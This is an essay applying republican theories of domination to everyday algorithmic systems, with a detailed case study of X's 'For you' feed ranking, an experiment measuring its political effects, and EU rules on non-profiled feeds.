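# Covert domination by the intelligent infrastructure of everyday life

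## What domination means, and how infrastructure could exercise it unseen

On an ordinary working day, a person can deal with half a dozen programs that rank, price, assign or advise. In an invented but typical case, a driver reads the morning's news in the order a social network ranked it. A ride-hailing app offers her trips one at a time, each with its fare, and tracks a rating that affects whether she keeps her account. At lunch, her landlord emails her a new lease with a rent that a pricing program recommended. In the evening, she asks an AI assistant whether to sign it. Nobody has threatened her all day, and most of these services were useful to her. They are examples of intelligent infrastructure, which is software that learns or decides automatically and that many everyday activities depend on.

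In political thought, a person is dominated when she is subject to a power that can interfere in her choices and that she cannot control or hold to account, whether or not anyone uses that power. If intelligent infrastructure can put people in this position, it matters who or what the dominator would be (the company, the program, or the arrangement of a whole market) and how control on such a scale could escape their notice. Most of the vocabulary comes from the republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party. The tradition runs from Roman law through the English and American opponents of royal power, and the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit led its revival in the late twentieth century.

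### The kind master

The Romans illustrated the idea with a stock figure, whom Pettit describes in an interview with the online magazine Persuasion. He is a slave whose gentle master lets him do nearly anything he likes and is gullible enough for the slave to outwit him daily. The Romans still considered him unfree because he had a master. *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (Pettit, 2002) quotes the seventeenth-century English republican Algernon Sidney, who wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world", just as much as one who serves the worst.

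O'Shea (2019), in *Are Workers Dominated?*, takes a definition of domination from Pettit's book *Republicanism* (1997). One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make.

For Pettit, interference is something an agent does on purpose that leaves someone with a worse choice than before, by removing an option, replacing it with another or misrepresenting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates all three with a bicycle. If someone crushes it, its owner can no longer ride. If someone slashes a tyre, she can ride only after a repair. If she is credulous and easily cowed, and someone tells her that only idiots ride bikes, she can still ride but may well not. Deceit and manipulation therefore count as interference, as do force and threats. Accidents don't count, and Hamilton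 (2025), in *Digital Domination*, gives the example of a passenger who unknowingly takes a stranger's favourite seat on the train.

The word "arbitrary" has caused the most trouble because it suggests whim, which is not what Pettit means. He calls a power arbitrary to the extent that nothing forces its holder to track the interests that the people under it avow, or readily would. He later switched to "uncontrolled", a better word for a power that the people subject to it have no effective way to check. A company can apply a rule with perfect consistency and still hold uncontrolled power over its users if it alone writes the rule and can change it whenever it likes.

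Domination can occur without interference, as it does under a kind master, and interference can occur without domination. A fair law interferes without dominating if something forces the lawmakers to track the common interests of those who live under it. The same is true of a friend who locks up an alcoholic's drink and is thanked for it, an example Hamilton borrows from Pettit. Skinner thinks domination and interference are equally opposed to freedom. Pettit thinks domination without interference is worse than interference without domination, and cites republican writers who praised the rule of law, even though it restricts people, and condemned benign masters and benign colonial rule. On the rival view, which defines freedom as simply the absence of interference, a kind master's slave has nothing to complain about while the kindness lasts, and neither does a driver whose app has treated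 her decently for six years.

There are two arguments that a power can be troubling even if nobody uses it. The first is that people who know about the power adapt to it. They flatter and second-guess whoever holds it, like the spouse in one of Pettit's examples who heaps praise on a bad-tempered partner. Hamilton applies this argument to advertising with the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted adverts on his other devices do not spoil the surprise. He is also adapting, but the inconvenience is trivial, and it would be a stretch to call him unfree because of it. The second argument concerns standing. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) reconstructs Pettit's view as the claim that the powerful party has turned each of my options into that option on the condition that he likes it. This is true even if I never find out and never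 adapt. When people do not notice the power that infrastructure has, the objection to it has to rest almost entirely on standing, because people do not adapt to a power they do not know about.

Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett also deny that self-restraint reduces domination. They hold that only an outside check does, by removing the option to interfere or attaching a penalty to it. On their view, a company's internal policy of good behavior does not reduce its domination, even if the policy is sincere, because it depends on the company's own will, as a master's kindness depends on his.

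### Is this too cheap?

Critics have long complained that capacities to interfere are everywhere. A strong man could overpower most people he passes, a persuasive one could talk gullible people out of their savings, and a roomful of students could drive out their professor if they all chose to. If all this is domination, then domination is a permanent feature of social life and hardly worth complaining about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this difficulty "cheap domination". Marilyn Friedman's remedy is to count only actual or attempted interference, but this excludes too much. A woman who avoids her husband's violence by constantly ingratiating herself with him would count as free of domination because her tactics worked.

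Gädeke has a better solution, which is to reserve the word "domination" for capacities that social rules and norms sustain. She imagines a mugger with a gun in a park. If the bare capacity to shoot is enough for domination, he dominates everyone within range, including a sunbather who has not seen him. If he has to point the gun first, domination is no longer distinct from interference. On Gädeke's account, a slaveholder dominates his slave, even if he is the weaker and slower of the two, because he has a lasting legal title, whereas the mugger merely has an opportunity.

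Gädeke's distinction sorts software cases fairly well. An engineer who could sabotage one user's news feed out of spite, and would lose his job for it, resembles the mugger. The company's power to close that user's account is durable, because its ownership of the servers and the terms of the contract keep that power in place. Gädeke denies that the mugger as such dominates anyone, and Pettit accepts that he does, but on either view the standing powers are the ones to look for.

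### Autonomy is a different thing to lose

Much writing about technology confuses domination with the loss of autonomy. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own beliefs and values. Hamilton calls it a sister concept to republican liberty and complains that writers on AI keep conflating the two.

Domination and damage to autonomy can occur separately. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who had been a slave, taught that no master could reach a person's judgement. If he was even partly right, someone can keep her own beliefs and values while a master holds every practical power over her. The reverse could happen to a woman who runs an advice program on her own computer, where she can inspect, change or delete it and nobody else has access. Over some years she asks it about meals, then friends, then work, until she can no longer tell what she would want without it. No one has power over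 her, so no one dominates her, but something has still gone wrong with her autonomy.

The remedies differ too. Domination calls for a check on whoever holds the power. The woman with the advice program has all the checks she needs but lacks practice in making up her own mind. The two losses overlap in manipulation, where one party interferes with another by changing what she believes or wants. O'Shea also notes an older republican worry that long subjection makes people servile. If it does, domination weakens autonomy over time.

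### Control that people do not notice

Everyone knew about slavery and the old law of marriage, the republicans' favourite examples of domination. In 1997 Pettit expected that both sides would usually know about a relation of domination, with backroom manipulation as the exception. But his definition doesn't require the victim to know. A man with a gun in his bag can dominate a sunbather who is unaware of the gun, but Gädeke explains that on Pettit's account the man himself must know he has it. The theory therefore allows covert domination but not unwitting domination. Oddly, this means that a company whose feed could swing its users' moods would not dominate them by that power until somebody in the company found out about it.

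Control is covert when its existence, source or purpose is hidden from the people subject to it. A hypothetical hotel-booking site can illustrate all three.

- The site shows each traveller a different order of hotels and different prices, and travellers assume that everyone sees the same page. Here the influence itself is hidden.
- Travellers know that reviews sway them, and take them for the reviews of other guests. One hotel chain wrote most of them. They can feel the influence and are wrong about its source.
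- The site says openly that it ranks the hotels, under the heading "best for you", and ranks them by the commission each one pays. Everything is in view except the purpose.

The same disclosure does not fix all three. A notice that results vary from person to person would help a traveller who thought everybody saw the same page, but not one who trusts "best for you". Purpose is the hardest to check from outside, because a ranking that serves the guest and one that serves the site may be the same on most days.

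In their 2019 work on online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion openly offers a person reasons, and coercion openly removes her acceptable alternatives, but a manipulator exploits weak points in her decision-making without her awareness, so that she acts on reasons that are not really hers. They argue that digital systems are well suited to manipulation because these systems collect evidence of each person's weak points, adjust to it in real time, and become so familiar that users stop noticing them. The definition fits manipulation by software, since a user who notices the trick can often avoid it. It fits some other cases less well, since a guilt trip can manipulate people who see what is going on.

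In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that power includes shaping what people want, so that no dispute arises. Some of his colleagues had studied power by asking who got their way in open disputes, and others had added the power to keep a question off the agenda. Lukes relied on Matthew Crenson's study of two steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed an ordinance against air pollution in 1949. Gary, where the air was about as dirty, waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to the reputation of U.S. Steel, the town's major employer, which hardly had to act.

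Lukes's idea is hard to prove. If people say they are content, an observer who claims that power has shaped their contentment needs more than a theory of what they ought to want. Crenson addressed this problem by comparing similar places. The same method is easier in principle with software, because a platform's operator can show half the users a different ranking and see whether the two groups' opinions diverge. Outsiders usually need the operator's permission to run such a test.

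Control can also go unnoticed even when nobody hides it. Haugaard and Pettit, in *A Conversation on Power and Republicanism*, discuss social structures, such as private property, that come to look natural and therefore seem less open to challenge. Thompson (2013), in *Reconstructing republican freedom*, goes further, arguing that modern domination works mainly through routine and system, which a theory built around arbitrary interference is bound to miss. Habit of this kind is hard to tell from ordinary acceptance, and much of what people accept without thinking, such as driving on one side of the road, does them no harm. Contestation requires an effective way for affected people to challenge a decision and have it changed. Hidden control is worse than visible control because people cannot contest decisions they do not know about.

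### What leaving costs

The objection that users can go elsewhere is weaker the more they would lose by leaving. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, two economists whom O'Shea quotes, made the same argument about employment, saying that an employer who dismisses a worker has no more authority over him than a shopper has over the grocer she stops using.

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the standard analysis of dependence in a 1962 article, "Power-Dependence Relations". One party depends more on another the more it wants what the other controls, and less the more easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. Emerson set the power of A over B equal to the dependence of B on A. In this sense, people depend on a system when they need what it provides and have no good alternative.

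Suppose a driver earns 700 a week through an app and could earn 550 in the best other job open to her. Her exit cost, what she loses by leaving the system, is 150 a week. The company can make her worse off by up to that amount, through lower fares or longer waits, before she would be better off leaving. Suppose leaving also means a one-off loss of 600 for new insurance and some days without work. If she expects to keep driving for twenty weeks, that adds 30 a week and raises her exit cost to 180. If a rival app opens and pays 690, her exit cost falls to 40, the 10 difference in pay plus the 30 from the one-off loss.

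Her beliefs about her alternatives matter as much as the alternatives themselves. If she believes that the other job pays 450, she will put up with a cut of 250 (leaving aside the one-off loss), and the extra 100 is due only to her mistake. O'Shea similarly argues that a feudal peasant's false belief that the Church controls his salvation increases the clergy's leverage over his schooling and his working day. A company can therefore gain the same power over people by keeping them unaware of their alternatives as by removing those alternatives.

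The company also depends on the driver, but much less than she depends on it. If another driver picks up her trips within the hour, the company hardly depends on her at all. Emerson listed ways the weaker party can restore some balance, including wanting less of what the stronger party offers, finding it elsewhere, and joining with others in the same position so that the stronger party cannot replace them all at once.

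Dependence can exist without domination. Most households depend completely on one water company, but this is fairly safe where a regulator can overrule the company and a customer can win a complaint. A relationship entered voluntarily can still be one of domination. O'Shea observes that a desperate person might rationally sell himself into slavery, and his consent would not limit what the new master may do. The chance that workers will quit restrains an employer's routine conduct, but it restrains him least with those who have nowhere else to go.

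Pettit's definition has a problem when applied to platforms. He treats an ordinary market offer as an addition to someone's options, so withholding it takes nothing away. Refusal becomes interference only when it pushes a person below what the local culture regards as normal, as when a pharmacist refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine. O'Shea objects that no such norm exists yet for Uber, Deliveroo and TaskRabbit, and that powerful companies help to set the norm once there is one. If everyone gets used to dismissal without notice, it stops counting as a loss. He would instead ask whether anyone can arbitrarily decide if a person has the material, social or political means to function as an equal citizen.

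His objection is good, because much of what platforms can do to people is done by not showing, not offering or not renewing things. But his replacement is narrower than it needs to be, because it leaves out power over things people badly want but could live without. It seems enough to say that cutting a person off from a system she depends on worsens her options, regardless of what people around her are used to.

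### Who would the dominator be?

There is little dispute about who can be dominated: only agents can. In *Domination and Subordination*, a reply to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, Pettit (2026) accepts that domination matters only insofar as its victims are natural persons. If a hospital or a ministry cannot function without one company's servers, that dependence matters for the sake of the people in it and the people it serves.

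Theorists disagree more about who or what can dominate. Pettit and Lovett insist that only an agent can, because to suffer domination is to have a master. Storms and diseases leave people vulnerable, but they wrong nobody, and domination is a complaint against someone. The agent can be a group if it is organised enough to hold intentions and act on them, as a company plainly is and an angry crowd of strangers usually is not. On the simplest view of intelligent infrastructure, then, the people who run it dominate and the software is their tool. Muldoon and Raekstad's *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* takes roughly this view of the apps that manage drivers and couriers.

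According to Hamilton, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms cannot dominate because they have no will. They add that handing public decisions to algorithms might even reduce domination, since it removes the discretion and moods of officials. But where a bank lends by algorithm, they say, citizens must have an equal influence over it, or the program may simply pass on the will of the people who made it. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit thinks that a bank that refuses a loan by the usual standards of banking does not dominate the customer, because it has no preference about how she should act and operates like a force of nature.

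That comparison is hard to accept for software, because a board of directors can change a lending threshold but not gravity. However mechanical a refusal looks, the customer is exposed to whoever can rewrite the rule. The same is true of workers under what the economist Yanis Varoufakis calls "algo-bosses", programs that set warehouse workers' loads and cut their hours with no way to contest the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers them as a possible case of mastery without a master, but a firm installed each of those programs and can overrule it. A machine with its own aims would be different, and Robert Sparrow has argued that even a friendly one would be our master.

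Radical republicans think that looking for a master misses a larger form of domination. Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination. It comes from how a social system is arranged, with no single agent directing it. He recovered the idea from nineteenth-century American labour reformers, who saw that a worker without land or tools could refuse any particular employer but not all of them. O'Shea quotes the writer Ivor Southwood, who compared the choices of workers like himself to a bunch of keys to identical cells. William Clare Roberts finds a related idea in Marx, who thought markets subject everyone in them, including owners, to the need to make a profit.

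Lovett uses a thought experiment to argue against the view that structures themselves can dominate. A few masters hold many slaves on an island, and one night the masters repent and sail away. The former slaves may be hungry and ill, and the poverty and habits of slavery remain, but nobody dominates them any more. On his view, structures such as the law of slavery make domination possible, and the people they empower do the dominating. This is a strong reply when the masters are human. But if the managers of a delivery company left and its software kept running, Lovett would have to say that the couriers' freedom had improved, even though the software would still set fares and close accounts and the couriers would have lost the last people they could appeal to.

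In *Nobody to shoot*, Lukes and Hayward (2012) disagree about what talk of power is for. Their title recalls the tenant farmer in *The Grapes of Wrath* who wants to know whom he can shoot when a bank takes his land. Lukes attributes power only to individual or collective actors whom we can reasonably hold responsible for limits on other people's freedom. Clarissa Hayward answers that structural limits are social in origin and that people can often change them, so a critic who ignores them overlooks significant unfreedom that could be remedied. Even Pettit, in the exchange with Haugaard, agrees that the unintended effects of social structures matter morally, though he does not call them domination.

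This disagreement matters in practice because the remedies differ. If an agent is in charge, one can constrain that agent. Otherwise, somebody has to change the arrangement itself, including who owns what, which alternatives exist and what the law permits. The radical reply is most convincing where many separate firms offer people the same terms, or where a social machine (a system of people and software whose joint behaviour follows from structured interaction between them) produces results that none of its members chose. It is least convincing where a single company could quickly change the terms, because blaming the structure then excuses the company.

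### Five questions

Five questions make it possible to compare systems as unlike as a news feed and a rent-setting program.

1. Who holds the power? It may be a person, a company, a government, the program itself or nobody in particular. The test is who could change the system's behaviour, and whether they know it.
2. What can it change? Someone's pay, home, movements, information or wants may be within its reach, and a power over where people live matters more than a power over which song comes next.
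3. Can the people affected see it? They may know that something influences them and still be wrong about where it comes from or what it is for.
4. What does leaving cost? Money is the easy part to count. Contacts, a work history and a good rating often stay behind, and people act on the cost they believe in.
5. Who can make the power answer? A court, a regulator, a union or the users themselves might do it, if they can get a decision changed against the holder's wishes.

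## X's feed: ranking what people see

X, the social network called Twitter until 2023, opens on a feed called "For you". A program assembles it separately for each user from posts by accounts she follows and accounts she doesn't. A second tab, "Following", shows only posts from accounts she follows, and in 2023 it listed them newest first. X's feed is one of the better-documented pieces of intelligent infrastructure because the company has published much of its ranking code and four academics tested the feed's effect on political opinion without needing the company's cooperation.

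### How a post reaches the top

X (2026) describes how its feed works in the notes to the May 2026 version of its code. When a user opens the app, the system looks up what she has recently liked, replied to and shared, and which accounts she follows. It then collects candidate posts from a store of recent posts by those accounts and from the whole network. To search the network, a retrieval program turns her history into a list of numbers and every post into another list of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals become candidates.

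Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, her own posts, posts she has already seen, posts from people she has blocked, and posts containing words she has muted.

Next comes the scoring. A neural network adapted from Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, estimates how likely she is to react to each remaining post in each of about fifteen ways. She might like it, reply, repost it, linger on it or follow its author. She might also mute the author, block him or report the post. The system combines these estimates into one number:

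score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + … 

Each P is the predicted probability of a reaction, and each w is a weight that sets how much that reaction counts. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. The system then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts she doesn't follow. It sorts the list by score and keeps the top posts. A final filter removes spam, gore and deleted posts.

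X says it has removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb from the system, so the network learns what is relevant to a user from her past behaviour, and no engineer has to write a rule that she should see more football. Someone still has to set the weights, which determine whether a reply is worth more than a like, and by how much. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that in the code Twitter published in 2023, a like counted for half a repost, a reply for 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered for 75.

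Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1 percent chance of replying to it. For an angry political post, the chances are 2 percent and 1 percent. Leaving other reactions aside, under the 2023 weights the photo scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.077, and the political post scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.28. The political post comes first, although she is five times less likely to like it. If an engineer cuts the weight of a reply from 27 to 2, the scores become 0.052 and 0.03, and the photo comes first. The posts and the predictions are the same as before, and she cannot see from her screen why the order changed.

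A user's likes can affect the predictions, and her follows and mutes can affect the candidates. She has no say over the weights. X's engineers set them, and the company's owner can tell the engineers what to do. According to the TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, outsiders have been able to propose changes to the code since August 2026, and X's engineers will consider their proposals.

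### What X has published since 2023

When X first released its feed code in 2023, Musk pledged to keep it up to date, but Social Media Today reports that the company never did. By January 2026, Musk was describing the feed as "purely AI" driven. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes his promise that month to publish the new algorithm within a week and to repeat this every four weeks. The January release showed the algorithm's structure but left out the weights, so readers could learn that a reply counted for a post and a block against it, but not how strongly, as heise online complained in *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The release also omitted the neural network's parameters and the data behind it.

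In May, X added a small trained model so that outsiders could run the whole process. It published the weights on 13 August, in a release that Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* describes as 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one. In that release, copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking the post, according to Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks X's rules remain closed, and the company says that opening them would help spammers. X also began piloting a page where some users can look up labels that limit the reach of their posts.

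All this is a large improvement on 2023, but users still have to trust that X's servers run the published code with the published weights. Outside researchers trained and ran the scoring system before the release, according to X's account in ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), but this only shows that the code works. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to invite third parties to check that the live system matches the code. Even if it matched perfectly, people would know how X ranks their posts but would have no way to change the ranking.

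### Seven weeks on the other feed

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States between July and September 2023. They used the polling company YouGov to recruit people who used X at least several times a month. Of 6,043 people who finished the opening survey, 4,965 also finished the closing one and make up the main sample. The researchers randomly assigned each person, with equal chances, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and returning for the closing survey.

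Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants (3,759) used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 percent (1,206) used the chronological one. Random assignment moved some users in each group to the other feed. The researchers then compared the users who were switched with those in the same group who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
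|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but none of the effects of switching it off are. The Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The investigations were the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Volodymyr Zelensky is the president of Ukraine. Some differences are off by a tenth because of rounding.

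Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval, 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

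The algorithm changed some people's views on particular issues, but neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The estimates for party identification and affective polarization are close to zero and fairly precise, which is evidence that any effects were small.

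### Why turning it off did so little

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see on each feed. Political content differed modestly between the two. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up 32 and 33 percent. Both feeds had more liberal posts than conservative ones, in a sample where Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than two to one. The mix of authors differed much more. News organisations' posts made up 26.7 percent of the chronological feed but 11.3 percent of the algorithmic one, while political activists' share was 21.5 percent on the first and 27.3 percent on the second. The algorithmic feed also had more entertainment.

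Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lack of effect from switching the algorithm off to the accounts users had followed while it was on. A user who sees an activist's post in the algorithmic feed may decide to follow him. If she later switches to the chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts she follows, she will still see his posts.

The data on followed accounts fit this explanation. Among the 2,387 participants whose lists the researchers could collect, those who were switched to the algorithm followed more conservative accounts, especially conservative activists. They did not follow more liberal accounts or fewer news outlets. Posts by conservative accounts also made up a larger share of what their chronological feeds contained, or would have contained had they opened them. The share was 9 percentage points, or 60 percent, higher than among people who had stayed chronological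 throughout. The groups did not differ in this way before the experiment. Participants who were switched off the algorithm barely changed the kinds of accounts they followed.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it has a gap. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on for seven weeks and then off again. The people who had it switched off had mostly been using it already, for however long they had been on the default feed. So the persistence is an inference from two different groups, who had chosen their original feeds. Chronological users were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The results held after the sample was reweighted to remove these differences, but reweighting can't remove differences that nobody measured. The researchers say that people who go to the trouble of choosing a chronological feed may want more control and may react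 differently to the same posts.

The raw figures favour their explanation. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the former chronological users scored 42.5 percent on Republican priorities, roughly catching up with the long-standing algorithmic users who kept it, who scored about 43. If the long-standing users had already gone through the same change, seven more weeks would have added little, and switching to a feed of accounts they already followed would not have reversed it.

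An opt-out therefore works better for people who have never used the algorithmic feed. They can avoid its influence by leaving it off, but someone who turns it off after years of use remains under much of that influence. A more thorough remedy might show her which accounts she found through recommendations and offer to unfollow them. She may well want to keep them, though. She did choose to follow them, and it would be presumptuous for anyone else to decide which of her choices were not really hers.

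### How much the result can bear

The effects are small for any one person. A rise of 5.5 points means that about one person in eighteen ended up with a different answer on the Trump investigations. Some of the individual estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Republican priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be trivial or about twice the reported estimate. The combined index is the safest figure because it doesn't depend on which question one picks.

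Small shifts can matter on a platform of this size. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), notes that about 21 percent of American adults say they use X, and that journalists and politicians carry what happens there into the rest of the media. But the effect can't simply be multiplied by some fifty million users, because most already had the algorithm on and the views of Democrats in the experiment hardly moved. The results came from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test such differences between groups reliably.

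The opinions are self-reported. Participants knew that the study was about X's feed but not what the researchers expected to find, so they were less likely to tailor their answers to please the researchers. The data on which accounts people followed isn't self-reported, because the researchers collected the lists directly, but it covers only participants who agreed to share them.

The evidence on compliance is also partly self-reported. About 85 percent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among the smaller, more willing group who ran the extension, 89 percent had the right setting. The main estimates compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it, and adjusting for self-reported compliance gave similar results. About a fifth of participants dropped out between the surveys, at almost the same rate in both arms, and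 the researchers' checks found no sign that this drove the findings.

The experiment's age is the hardest limitation to get around. It ended in September 2023, almost a year before Musk endorsed Trump, and X has since replaced the ranking system with one built on Grok. Nobody can infer the effect of today's feed from these figures. It may be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction, and there is no reason to expect a conservative shift in a country with a different mix of active posters.

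### Facebook in 2020 and other experiments on ranking

The X result surprised people partly because a larger study had found no detectable change in users' political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users engaged less with the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Related studies on Meta's platforms found that like-minded content was common and that reshared posts amplified political news, but they also found no measurable effects on opinion. According to Laspra, the provisional conclusion was that algorithms seemed to have no measurable direct political effect.

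The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Meta's experiment switched the algorithm off, and switching it off had no effect on X either. Switching the algorithm off can't show whether the feed never influenced anyone or had already influenced people and led them to follow accounts they still follow. This doesn't mean that Facebook's feed was secretly moving opinions in 2020. Facebook is a different platform, where politics plays a smaller part, and nobody has published an experiment that switches its algorithm on for users who had been without it.

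Experiments in which people stop using a platform give some evidence that followed accounts matter, because leaving removes those accounts. People who gave up Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. A similar experiment in 2020 found fewer net self-reported votes for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving also removes friends, groups and adverts, so neither study isolates the effect of followed accounts.

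An independent study on X, which Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down within the algorithmic feed. This changed affective polarization, which had not changed in the 2023 experiment. The likely reason is that the extension moved one kind of post, chosen for its bearing on how people feel about their opponents, whereas X's algorithm changed many things at once, including adding comedians and removing newspapers. A feed can therefore shift party feeling even though X's algorithm didn't in 2023, and the researchers did this by choosing which posts to move, without controlling the platform.

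Research on search engines has had similar results. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson's 2015 experiments, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, found that the order of search results can influence people's behaviour and political beliefs. Other studies found little evidence that Google's search or YouTube's recommendations mainly show people opinions they already hold. These findings are compatible because the experiments tested what a slanted order could do, while the other studies examined whether the order people actually get is slanted towards their own views.

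### By-product or steering?

A feed could tilt conservative because somebody at the company decided to favour conservative posts, or because the company set the weights to get as many reactions as possible at a time when conservative posts in the United States happened to draw more of them. The extension would have recorded the same hundred posts either way. Gauthier and colleagues measured what the algorithm promoted and what happened to the people who saw it, but they have no data on anyone's reasons for designing it that way.

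Several findings fit the by-product explanation. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological one. Entertainment gained more than politics. Liberal activists gained about as much as conservative activists (3.1 points against 2.8), which would be odd if the system were designed to help one side. An earlier study found that Twitter's first feed algorithm, introduced in 2016, favoured right-wing content years before Musk bought the company. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, interprets the result as a side effect of ranking for attention.

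The case for steering rests mostly on other evidence. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the media researcher Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier versions of the code revealed preferences for Musk's own posts and measurements favouring Republican over Democratic ones. That is one expert's reading, and the code alone can't establish what effect these preferences had. Wiedemann also argues that the newer system, a model trained on reactions, learns that anger keeps people on the platform, and that populist and right-wing accounts get more than their share of angry reactions. Musk would then no longer need to ask his programmers for a bias, because the model would learn one in training. This is a plausible account of how a feed could tilt, but it doesn't establish intent, because the same tilt could arise without anyone intending it.

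People who post on X learn what the ranking rewards and write more of it, and users' reactions to those posts become data for the next round of ranking. Users therefore help shape the feed, but only the company can change the ranking weights for everyone.

Better evidence could come from internal instructions, which would show what managers asked for. Without those, an outside team with access to the real model could have it score pairs of posts that differ only in their politics, then compare the scores. The August release makes this kind of test easier for the present system, but it can't show what the company was doing in the summer of 2023.

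Intent matters less for domination than for blame. X's managers meet Pettit's condition that a dominator know of its power, because they have had a published estimate of that power since February 2026. They could change the feed's weights at any time to move opinion, and no user could stop them, so the power is uncontrolled even if nobody at X has ever used it for politics.

The obvious objection is that a newspaper editor also influences readers by choosing what goes on the front page, and nobody calls those readers dominated. The posts in a feed are also open attempts to persuade, written by other people (unlike a chatbot's answers), and users can ignore them or move to the other tab. The objection is right about most of what the experiment measured. Someone who reads an activist's arguments, decides to follow him and comes to agree with him has not suffered interference. But a newspaper's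 readers all see the same front page, so they can compare it with a rival's and complain about its slant. A user of X sees a page that nobody else has, labelled as being for her, and she doesn't see the news reports that have dropped out of it. If the company tilted that page to change her mind, it would be manipulating her, and she would find it hard to notice. The 2023 experiment shows that ranking is influential enough to make this a reasonable concern, but gives no reason to think X has done so.

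### Europe's opt-out

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that is not based on profiling, meaning that it does not use a picture of the individual built from her data. This requirement fits the republican theory fairly well, because users can leave personalised ranking without losing their contacts, and their ability to do so does not depend on the company's goodwill.

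Only 0.2 percent of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed, according to an unnamed European Commission official quoted in mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), an Armenian news report. By contrast, 24 percent of the American participants used X's chronological feed in 2023, though they were unusually active users. Part of the reason may be that a feed of accounts people have chosen is worth reading, whereas TikTok without personalisation loses most of what people go there for, so offering that option does little to make it easier to leave the personalised feed.

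The opt-out also has the weakness that the X experiment exposed, and it leaves the weights of the main feed entirely to the company.

Enforcement has only recently reached the ranking itself. In July 2026, MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported that the Commission had found Facebook and Instagram in violation of the Act over addictive design, including personalised recommendations. On 6 November the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's main feed. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objects that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. An official told reporters that this was the first time the Commission had directly addressed recommendation based on engagement. Asked about radicalisation, another said that the investigation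 had concentrated on mental health because the evidence there was strongest. The TikTok case therefore does not address the political effects that Gauthier and colleagues measured.

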